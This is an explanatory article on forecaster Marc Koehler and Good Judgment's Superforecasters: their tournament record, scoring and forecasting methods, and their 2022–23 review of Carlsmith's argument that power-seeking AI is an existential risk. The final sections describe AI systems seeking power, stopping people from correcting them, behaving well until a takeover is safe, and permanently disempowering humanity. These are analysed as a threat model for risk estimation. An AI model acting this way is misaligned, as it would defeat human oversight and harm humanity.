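# Marc Koehler and Good Judgment's forecasts about artificial intelligence

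## Marc Koehler's career and record as a forecaster

Marc Koehler is a former American diplomat who rose to the top of several prediction markets, including one inside the US intelligence community, and became an executive of Good Judgment Inc. The company sells probability forecasts and forecasting training. It grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a university research team that won a forecasting tournament the US government ran from 2011 to 2015. Its main asset is a pool of "Superforecasters", whom it chooses for their outstanding records of accuracy. Some of them have since estimated the probabilities of effects that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might have on the world. How seriously to take those estimates depends partly on how accurate the Superforecasters' earlier forecasts were.

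Koehler's first career was in the US Foreign Service. In Washington he worked at the State Department and the Pentagon, for the National Security Council, in the White House Situation Room and in the vice president's office. Abroad he served in China, Taiwan, South Korea, Nepal, Hong Kong and Sweden. These details come from the show notes to his interview on the forecasting podcast NonProphets (*Ep. 69*, 2019). The vice president was Dick Cheney, so Koehler worked in that office sometime between 2001 and 2009. The notes have no dates for his other postings or his move into forecasting.

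By January 2019 he was a vice president of Good Judgment, in charge of government relations and co-head of analytics. The page for Good Judgment's *Future of Foresight webinar* lists him as senior vice president. In the webinar he discussed an article from the November–December 2020 issue of *Foreign Affairs* with Philip Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic, who wrote it. The page calls the article "new", so he was promoted around the end of 2020 or earlier. He still had the title in 2022. By March 2026 the company's team page, which survives as a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Our Team*, listed him as a special advisor, separately from the management team.

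His reputation as a forecaster rests on his rankings. The podcast's hosts say he was once the top forecaster on three platforms at the same time: the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal government market whose traders had access to classified information; the Good Judgment Project's market for superforecasters; and Hypermind, a prediction market outside government. The hosts don't give a date, his scores or the number of competitors, but it can't have been before the 2014–15 season, because the project had no superforecaster market until the tournament's fourth year.

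A trader's rank in a prediction market depends on both accuracy and activity, so the top trader isn't necessarily the most accurate forecaster. Traders in the intelligence community's market bought and sold shares in future events with points instead of money, and a logarithmic formula set the prices. Under such a formula, a trader who moves the price of "yes" from *p* to *q* gains an amount proportional to ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens, and to ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. Moving a price from 50% to 80% therefore earns 0.47 units if the event happens and loses 0.92 if it doesn't. Traders make points by correcting prices that other people got wrong, and they make more by doing it often. A top rank also means more against strong competitors. Koehler led three separate markets at once, which makes luck a poor explanation, but outsiders can't tell how far ahead he was without the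 scores.

Very little of Koehler's own thinking is in print. The sources are the 2019 interview, which covered subjects including classified information, North Korea and Taiwan; the webinar; and a short 2022 article on forecasting accuracy that he wrote with a colleague. He has made no known public statement on AI. A panel produced the company's study of AI risk, so its numbers are not evidence of his personal views.

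### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament under the name Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, IARPA supported five university teams and asked them to find the best ways to collect and combine probability estimates from crowds. One question from September 2011 was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Others were about oil prices, pandemics, and clashes in the East China Sea.

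Most of the tournament's questions looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the organisers chose ones where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, according to Daniel Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), a review for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The tournament therefore tested foresight over months, on events of a fairly familiar kind.

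The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online, who together made over a million forecasts. The volunteers were 40 years old on average, and 83% were men. The project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a paper from Tetlock's team, reports that the project's best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50/50 on 86.2% of daily forecasts.

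Each year the project named the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams, where they could argue with one another on private forums. About 70% kept that status the next year, whereas nearly all would have lost it if their scores had been luck. Across all the volunteers, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65. Kokotajlo takes this as proof that luck wasn't the main cause. That seems right, but the new teams probably helped too, since teams in the same tournament were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. Some of what looks like lasting personal talent may have come from working in a team.

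According to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, the research project's team saw a market for its best forecasters and soon formed a company, Good Judgment. The company now earns money from consulting, training workshops and access to superforecasters. It also runs a free public site, Good Judgment Open, where it looks for new recruits.

### Brier scores and calibration

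IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score, a measure from a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster states and what then happens, added up over the possible outcomes, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance also gives 20% to its not happening. If it happens, the score is

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

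If the event happens, a forecaster who said 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32, four times worse than the 0.08 for a forecast of 80%. If it doesn't happen, the more cautious forecast does better, scoring 0.72 against 1.28. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Some platforms count only the "yes" half of the sum, which exactly halves the score on a yes-or-no question (Hypermind, 2026). Scores from different platforms can't be compared without knowing which version each one uses.

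Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report what they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is 2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*². The slope of that expression in *q* is 4(*q* − *p*), which is zero only where *q* equals *p*, so reporting a probability above or below *p* makes the expected score worse.

Calibration is a narrower idea, meaning that events a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated and nearly useless, for instance by quoting the historical average on every question without distinguishing between cases. The Brier score penalises that too, because a calibrated forecaster who always speaks with confidence *p* averages 2*p*(1 − *p*). Kokotajlo uses this formula to interpret the tournament's scores. A forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages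 0.32, which is about the middle of the field, while one who does the same at 93% averages about 0.13. In the second year, random guessing would have scored 0.53, and the best superforecaster, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14.

Good Judgment still reports its results this way. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports scores of 0.086 for the company's forecasters and 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket, across 16 races on the eve of the election. Those figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call. A Republican win there would have made them 0.108 and 0.130. That single result changes each score by more than the original gap of 0.015, which is a reason to prefer the tournament's hundreds of questions as evidence.

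### The contest with the classified market

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts who could read secret material. It became public in November 2013, when the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for such analysts. Tetlock later put the project's lead over the classified market at "25 or 30 percent". A 30% lead here apparently means a Brier score 30% lower.

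The claim usually rests on a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues. They compared forecasts on 139 questions that ran both in the tournament and on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The project's best method had an average score of 0.15, which was 34.7% better than the market's 0.23 (lower is better).

In March 2022, Yagudin and colleagues at the research consultancy Arb reviewed this evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* and argued that people had drawn the wrong lesson from it. They wrote that what matters is how the project combined its forecasts. The plain average of its forecasters did notably worse than the analysts' market, while its own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. The project had a big lead only when it used an algorithm called "All Surveys Logit".

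That algorithm averages the latest forecasts from selected people in the project's survey groups, giving more weight to those with a better record, more expertise and a more promising psychological profile. It then moves the average closer to 0% or 100%. This adjustment makes sense because each person has only part of the available evidence, so their forecast stays closer to 50% than it would if they had all of it. For example, a weighted average of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. Squaring those odds, which is one possible adjustment, gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. A market has no such step, and the classified market also seems to have had few trades, which makes prices slow to reflect what traders know.

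Goldstein and colleagues also chose this algorithm from about twenty after seeing the results, and the best of twenty will usually look better than it is. They answered that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it, so the choice can't account for much of the 34.7% lead. The scoring may also have favoured the survey forecasts somewhat. Averaging daily scores question by question encourages people to overstate the chance of anything that could happen early and close the question. Only the project's survey forecasters, not the market traders, worked under that incentive.

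In the discussion under the Arb article, Tim Oliver pointed out that the winning algorithm drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Misha Yagudin replied with a 2017 paper in which Mellers and others wrote that superforecasters had beaten the analysts by roughly 30%. Oliver called that statement an error. A representative of Good Judgment then confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool, and Arb corrected its article.

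Oliver also doubted that anyone could know how much of the lead came from the algorithm. Goldstein's team had listed other possible explanations, including payment (the project's volunteers got $150 in gift cards for a year's work) and a tendency to trust information more because it is secret. Another commenter noted that intelligence analysts specialise, so a trader in the classified market might have been an expert on the Horn of Africa guessing at the price of the rouble. Nobody has separated these effects. I wouldn't credit the algorithm with the whole lead, but the tie between the two prediction markets suggests that much of it came from how the forecasts were combined. The tie is also impressive in itself, because volunteers without access to secrets matched people who had it.

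Researchers also disagree about how strong a competitor the classified market was. An earlier study by Stastny and Lehner found it more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. Those reports rarely contain probabilities, so five outside analysts read them and estimated the probabilities their authors would have given. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that these estimates were about as accurate as the analysts' own forecasts, with a correlation of 0.98, so the reports' measured accuracy could depend on who read them. If Mandel is right, beating the market doesn't establish that a forecaster also beat the intelligence community's ordinary work.

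Koehler, Good Judgment's senior vice president, co-signed the company's 2022 reply with Urtubey De Césaris, a director of the company. They conceded that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion. They said the company had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and none comparing a superforecaster market with the classified one. They also doubted that Ignatius could have relied on Goldstein's data, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when the column appeared.

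They offered an indirect comparison. In the third year, the algorithm beat the classified market by 34.7%. In the fourth, when a superforecaster market existed, the company's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between that market and the same algorithm. Together, the two results suggest that superforecasters trading among themselves would have beaten the analysts by a similar margin. This inference is reasonable but limited, because it combines results on different questions from different years, and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that two methods are equally good. The authors call it the closest they can come with the available data.

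The company's claim is now more careful. By March 2026 its track-record page, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record*, credited the lead of "over 30%" to Good Judgment rather than to superforecasters alone, although the heading above it still said that superforecasters beat "all head-to-head competitors". Koehler's career complicates the comparison between superforecasters and the intelligence community's market, because he was a superforecaster who was also, at some point, that market's top trader. It is unknown whether he was already trading there in 2013–14, when Goldstein's team made its comparison.

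## How superforecasters turn a political question into a probability

In his 2019 interview on NonProphets, Koehler spent about ten minutes on how superforecasters think and almost eight on how the US government should build a forecasting capacity. The hosts also asked him about framing the right question, forecasting Kim Jong-un, a possible new crisis in the Taiwan Strait, and the "Thucydides trap", the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to end up at war. Another segment, on times when the truth is unwelcome, used the example of the plutonium reactor that North Korea helped Syria build. The show notes list these topics with time stamps but don't include his answers. Superforecasters' method is well documented because the Good Judgment Project's researchers tested many of its steps in experiments.

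### Writing the question

Forecasters start with a broad worry, such as whether China is becoming more aggressive, and turn it into a question with a deadline and criteria for settling it. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that a rigorous question passes the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without arguing about the wording.

Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2024) is a question about Taiwan and China with a deadline of 1 October 2025. A "yes" required at least two deaths in total among the two sides' soldiers, militia and police, and cyberattacks alone didn't count. If it was unclear whether someone belonged to those forces, an accusation from any UN member state other than China was enough.

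Exact questions are often too small to interest policymakers. Tetlock's example is whether the Philippine and Chinese navies will clash, which is easy to verify but reveals little about China's aims. He suggests asking many small questions that bear on the same large one, such as questions about fishing rights, defence spending, drone sales and disputed islands. Margaret Levi, who was in the audience, objected that a country might act on any of these for a passing reason, so they might not add up to aggression. Tetlock agreed that the answers only shift the odds.

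People can also answer a different question from the one they were asked. Tournament forecasters were asked whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. Some took this to mean "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and said no. The best superforecasters listed several ways polonium could have got there, gave a higher probability, and were right.

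### Finding a base rate and adjusting it

Next, forecasters look for a base rate. A wedding guest wondering whether the marriage will last should start from the share of marriages that end in divorce, about 40% in Britain, and only then consider how happy the couple look. The science writer Chivers (2021) uses this example to explain the "outside view" (the general rate) and the "inside view" (the details of the case).

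In 2002 US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found no sign that the analysts had considered how common such weapons were. About 13% of all countries and 17% of Middle Eastern countries had them. A probability of 17% is odds of about 1 to 5, so raising it to 95%, or 19 to 1, takes evidence that is about 95 times as likely if the weapons exist as if they don't. This calculation is weakest in its choice of comparison group. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so 17% was probably too low a starting point.

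Chang's team also tested whether people can learn this. They randomly assigned volunteers to a training module of less than an hour, which covered base rates, updating and common biases. Over the tournament's four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than those of untrained forecasters. In the last year, trained forecasters could tick a box for each principle they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes did better, with an average standardised score of 0.17, against 0.37 for forecasts with no box ticked. But the forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so the difference may arise because careful people are more likely to look for comparisons.

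A forecast that starts from a sensible base rate can still score badly. In September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the chance of a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best of them started at about 20%, the historical rate for four months, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*), about what a constant forecast of 15% would have scored. Events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven, so the score isn't evidence of bad judgment.

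After finding a base rate, forecasters move it up or down for the facts of the case. The danger is reacting to facts that don't matter. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a forecaster estimating the chance that two flips of a fair coin both land heads. Without further knowledge, the answer is 25%. Someone who learns the first result will say 0% or 50%, and that variation reflects real information. Someone who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. Someone who hears the result of an unrelated flip and mistakes it for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but that variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome. When Satopää's team applied this model to the tournament, they found that training had worked mainly by reducing noise, even though its designers had meant it to correct biases.

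### Working in a team

Team members bring facts and arguments, and each leaves with a revised forecast of their own. Mellers and colleagues assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in online teams, which had up to 15 members in the second year. These are the second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
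|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teams helped more than training did, especially near the end. The superforecasters did best by far, but they also worked harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, so the table can't separate the effects of talent and effort.

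Tetlock thinks groupthink was a minor threat in the tournament because the teams met online and had no leader. Government offices do have leaders, and fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of the research, reports that the gains from teamwork shrink when decisions come from the top and that overconfident members can mislead a group. An agency that copied the teams but kept its usual hierarchy might therefore benefit much less from them.

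### Updating

Forecasters revise their numbers as news comes in. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied over 400,000 forecasts from the tournament and found that the most accurate people made frequent, small changes. Weaker forecasters tended to re-enter their old number or to make rare, large jumps. But the people who moved in small steps owed their advantage to better first forecasts, which left them less to correct. Someone whose first forecast is far off won't gain much by making small changes too.

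Before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, the superforecasters put the chance of a vote to leave at about 15%, while London bookmakers offered close to even odds. When one poll showed a majority for independence, the superforecasters raised their estimate to about 30%, then lowered it as other polls contradicted that result. Scotland voted to stay in the United Kingdom.

Forecasters can also err by neglecting to update their forecasts. When tournament forecasters gave a probability of 100% in the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, which Mellers and colleagues attribute to a lack of updating. Even in the last fifth, they were right only about 90% of the time.

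### Combining and scoring

The organiser then combines the individual probabilities into one. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by cancelling noise, so it does little to correct an error that everyone shares. Prediction markets and more complex formulas also reduce bias and extract more information.

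According to Tetlock, the project made ordinary volunteers' average forecasts almost as accurate as superforecasters' by pushing them towards 0% or 100%. The adjustment did little for superforecasters, who had already pooled what they knew. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked whether superforecasters would do better if they worked alone and their average was then adjusted the same way. Tetlock answered that even combining the forecasts of separate superforecaster teams, which hardly communicated, brought little benefit.

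Scoring comes last, and it requires numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as good odds. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when such phrases replace numbers. They rounded each of 888,328 tournament forecasts to the middle of the range that a verbal category would cover. Average scores became 31% worse with two categories, 12% worse with three levels of confidence, and only 0.7% worse with the seven phrases that US intelligence agencies now use.

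Superforecasters lost far more, 562% with two categories and 6% with the seven official phrases. The first figure is so large partly because their scores were already close to zero. For most forecasters, then, the official phrases reduce accuracy only slightly if readers take each one to mean the middle of its range, but readers often don't. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) asked policy experts and former analysts what "moderately likely" meant, and most answers ran from 50% to 75%.

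### The method applied to Taiwan

In 2021 six superforecasters estimated the risk of war over Taiwan and shared their work with Chivers, who described it in the online magazine UnHerd. He kept them anonymous and named no company, so their numbers can't be attributed to Good Judgment or to Koehler. The same group had earlier made forecasts about Covid variants.

Their main question was whether a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people before 2026. One forecaster started by noting that China had not invaded since 1949. If the chance of an invasion in any five-year period were 50%, the chance of 70 years without one would be 0.5¹⁴, or about one in 16,000.

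This rules out a high base rate but doesn't give an exact figure. A standard rule for rare events adds one to the number of events and two to the number of periods, which gives 1/16, or about 6%. But the forecasters' question was about deaths, and fighting over Taiwan's outlying islands killed hundreds of soldiers in the 1950s. Counting just one five-year period as a "yes" doubles the estimate to 2/16, or 12.5%.

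The six then adjusted for the current situation. China's military was catching up with America's, and one forecaster thought Taiwan had wasted money on fighter jets that the first missiles would destroy. But a war would be a huge gamble, and every Chinese leader had a reason to leave it to a successor. Their estimates ranged from 8% to 23%, with a median of 14%.

They also made conditional forecasts. If China invaded, they gave an 83% chance that the US would come to Taiwan's aid and about 75% that it would try to sink the invasion ships. They put China's chance of winning at 57% in a war before 2026 and 66% in one between 2031 and 2035. Their forecasts imply a chance of at most about 12% (14% times 83%) that China invades and the US helps Taiwan. This is an upper limit because the 14% also covers conflicts without an invasion.

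No such conflict happened before 2026, so the 14% forecast has a good Brier score of 0.04. The 83% forecast can't be scored, because the invasion it was conditional on didn't happen. This is a general weakness of conditional forecasts about disasters, which are often the forecasts governments most want.

The question on Good Judgment Open resolved "No", and the crowd of 116 people finished at 1%. That forecast earned a nearly perfect score of 0.0002, but one result is very weak evidence of accuracy. "No" was 99% likely if the true chance was 1% and 90% likely if it was 10%, so the result favours 1% over 10% by only 1.1 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 would take about 24 independent questions with the same result, and Taiwan questions from successive years aren't independent. The 1% was also the crowd's final forecast, made when the deadline was close. Anyone can join the site, so it isn't a superforecaster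 estimate.

### Questions about the chip rivalry

Forecasters can break down competition over technology in the same way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, ran Foretell, a crowd forecasting project on technology and security. One of its webinars was about "decoupling", the separation of the American and Chinese semiconductor industries.

US-China decoupling has no set date and no agreed test, so a question writer has to find events that would indicate it. One question might be whether US exports of chipmaking equipment to China will be below a given value in 2027, according to official trade statistics. Another might be whether the US government will put a particular Chinese chipmaker under export controls by 30 June. Both questions are easy to settle, but the answers could be misleading. Exports might fall because Chinese firms had stockpiled machines the year before, and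 official statistics miss smuggled goods.

Tetlock connects small questions to a large one by asking in advance how likely each result would be under each view. Suppose people agree that a fall in exports has an 80% chance if the industries are separating and a 40% chance if they aren't. If exports then fall, the odds of separation double, so someone who started at 50% should move to 67%. Several results can move opinion further if they don't all measure the same thing. These questions and numbers are illustrations. CSET's page about the webinar gives no forecasts, and no forecast by Koehler on chips or Taiwan is known.

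### Why governments have been slow to adopt it

In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a forecasting programme meant to support US government decisions. Ciocca and colleagues list 14 US programmes of this kind since 1994, including a market in geopolitical events that the Pentagon's research agency closed in 2003 after controversy about betting on national security. Perry World House (2021), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that governments had mostly failed to adopt crowd forecasting despite evidence that it improves accuracy.

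Ciocca and colleagues give mostly bureaucratic reasons. Some programmes advanced the science without a clear user in mind. The benefits are harder to see than those of a stealth aircraft, and many projects end after research funding stops but before they enter routine use. Tetlock puts more weight on status. He has suggested that US intelligence tournaments lapsed because they exposed how inaccurate experienced analysts were, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*. At a conference in June 2026, he said that prominent experts have little reason to give numbers, since the best they can do is tie (Harvard Kennedy School, *How should policymakers use forecasting*, 2026). Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for the second is mostly the impression of Tetlock, whose team won the tournament.

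Britain has gone further with an internal platform called Cosmic Bazaar, which Ciocca and colleagues call a success. But its results are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it improved officials' forecasts. In the US, Ciocca's team interviewed 25 policy experts and former analysts. Most preferred percentages to words, and nearly all wanted analysts who disagreed with the crowd's forecast to explain why. They were less keen on requiring analysts to include the forecast in every report.

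The tournament's forecasts came an average of 76 days before their questions closed, while many foreign policy decisions depend on what happens years later. Some officials also worry that numbers make guesses look scientific. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". fp21 points out that better forecasts don't necessarily lead to better policy, because policymakers often ignore them.

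Even officials who listen to forecasts can misread a low probability as reassurance. One of the six Taiwan forecasters told Chivers that a 14% chance of war was "quite a big deal", because the harm would be so great. A probability alone can't settle how much to spend on preparing for war, which also depends on the costs and on what a country is willing to risk. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke at the same 2026 conference as Tetlock, wants predictions to inform officials up to the point of decision, with a human responsible for what happens next.

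## Good Judgment's forecasts on the risk from advanced AI

In 2022 and 2023 Good Judgment asked superforecasters how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid the company $231,000 for the work. The superforecasters reviewed a report by Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, and gave their own probabilities for each step of his argument. They also estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely it was to lead to disaster.

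Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, wrote reviews. They first worked alone, and Good Judgment collected their answers in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and twelve more superforecasters joined. The final figures are the medians of everyone's last forecasts. Sources date those forecasts to either April or May 2023.

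No known document names Koehler as a participant. A public spreadsheet of the first answers identifies the reviewers only by labels such as "Superforecaster AI Expert #1", and four of the 21 declined to publish their reviews.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to disaster into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. They concern what he calls APS systems. Such a system has advanced capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, and it understands what it could gain from having power over people. His premises, with the probabilities he gave them in 2021, were that by 2070:

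1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total (65%).
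5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

The argument depends on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A system pursuing the wrong objective would therefore have a reason to gain money, computers and influence. Unlike a leaking nuclear plant, it would also have a reason to stop people from correcting the problem.

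Multiplying the six probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith would have added a point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. He also warned that the numbers were unstable. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the result ran from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, before the superforecasters began, he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

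### Where the superforecasters disagreed

The table compares his original numbers with the superforecasters' medians. The two middle columns are for the first round, when the reviewers worked alone.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | AI experts, first round | Generalists, first round | Whole panel, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 89.5% | 82% | 90% |
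| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 65% | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 40% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 10% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 20% | 95% | 40% |
| Overall risk | 5% | 0.15% | 0.35% | 1% |

The final panel's median probabilities for the first three premises of Carlsmith's argument multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Its medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The panel thus expected dangerous systems to be feasible and tempting to build, but expected the damage to stay limited.

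Carlsmith gives several reasons for optimism about the fourth and fifth premises. Smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings. Companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, and a frightening accident could lead to recalls, new laws or an international ban. Countries have held back from some technologies before, such as human cloning. A trillion dollars of damage is also far less severe than the end of human control. It is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and one estimate he cites puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion. So a 5% chance that such damage would grow into a permanent loss of power isn't obviously too low.

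He also explains how correction could fail. AI might improve so fast that people have little time to learn from early failures. Safer systems might cost more or work less well, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. A system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release because an early attempt to take power would be too risky. Its good behaviour would then be little evidence that it was safe, which weakens the case for relying on warnings.

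Someone could believe that AI systems will take power and still reject the sixth premise, for example because they expect those systems to create a good future. Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his published response to the study, that this premise is largely a matter of ethics, so he was less inclined to defer to the panel's 40%. A good record of forecasting elections and wars is little help here, since no event could show whose answer was right.

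### How AI experts compared with generalists

Both groups of reviewers estimated a very low overall risk in the first round, but for different reasons. Compared with the generalists, the AI experts thought safe systems would be harder to build but trillion-dollar damage was about a third as likely. On the last premise, the AI experts' median was 20% and the generalists' was 95%. Each group had only ten or eleven people, so a few individuals can change a median substantially.

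Individual answers ranged from 5% to 91.5% for feasible APS systems and from 0.001% to 100% for trillion-dollar damage. Estimates of the overall risk ranged from zero to 15% among those who gave a single number, while one generalist answered "20% or around 0%". Another reviewer made two sets of forecasts, based on different meanings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. Some of the spread may therefore come from different readings of the questions.

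Five of the 21 reviewers put the overall risk at 5% or more, at least as high as Carlsmith's original figure, and three of those five were AI experts. Among the 18 who gave a single number, the median was about 0.3% but the mean was 2.6%. The median barely reflects how high the highest estimates were, so the mean is also relevant to anyone who thinks those few reviewers might be right.

Expertise doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes a China specialist called Marc who became a superforecaster but at first did badly on questions about China. He did much better on Africa, where he had no professional experience, and needed "some serious de-biasing work" before his China forecasts were as good. Marc is probably Koehler, whose first name and background match. His record is a reason not to assume that the ten AI experts were the more accurate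 group, though one person's results on China are weak evidence about AI forecasts.

### Why the numbers don't multiply

The final medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but the median for the overall risk was 1%. The two figures can be consistent, because the median of several people's products needn't equal the product of their medians. Suppose three people judge two premises. One answers 90% and 20%, another answers 20% and 90%, and the third answers 20% for both. The median for each premise is 20%, which gives a product of 4%. But the three people's products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%.

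The product of the medians can also be higher than the median for the overall risk. In the first round, the medians of all the reviewers multiplied to about 0.9%, three times their overall median of 0.3%. So 1% is the better summary of what the final panel believed about the whole argument, and 0.2% may not be a forecast that anyone made.

Some individuals also gave inconsistent answers. One AI expert gave the six premises 67.5%, 72%, 70%, 7%, 5% and 6%, which multiply to about 0.007%, but put the overall risk at 5%, about 700 times higher. This reviewer may have forgotten to assume that the earlier premises were true. The last three figures would fit an overall risk of 5% quite well if they were unconditional probabilities of trillion-dollar damage, loss of power and catastrophe. The reviewer may also have been counting other routes to disaster.

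Such cases support a common objection to Carlsmith's approach, known as the multiple-stage fallacy. People often hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and over a long chain of premises this caution can make the final estimate far too low. If each of six premises deserves 99%, the product is 94%, but someone who never goes above 90% will get at most 53%. People may also underestimate how much they would change their minds if the early premises came true. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, a complete loss of control might look much more likely than it does today.

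In its survey, Good Judgment asked the reviewers whether their products differed from their direct estimates. For most of them the two numbers match, apart from rounding, which suggests that they took the product as their answer. Their answers therefore can't show whether the method biased them. The exceptions include three reviewers whose direct estimates were clearly higher than their products (5% against 0.007%, 15% against 0.4%, and 5% against 2.8%) and one whose direct estimate was lower (12% against 16%). This suggests a downward bias, but the evidence comes from very few people.

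Carlsmith accepts that the danger is real. He also notes that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote his own argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he admits he was already used to thinking about it with six.

Another critic, who reviewed the report outside Good Judgment's study and whose probabilities for the premises multiplied to 30%, objected to its focus on avoiding disaster. The critic argued that forecasters should ask how the world could reach a stable state in which nobody releases a system that takes power, because with many developers, preventing one bad release isn't enough. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters, but he thought that asking about good futures in general would bring in too many other problems, including the misuse of safe AI. The critic's narrower point is still sound, because people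 can easily picture one dangerous system and forget how many chances there would be to build another.

### When AGI might arrive

For the additional questions, AGI meant software that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The panel's final median forecasts were a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The panel gave a 6% chance that, if AGI existed by 2070, losing control of it would lead to human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential by 2200.

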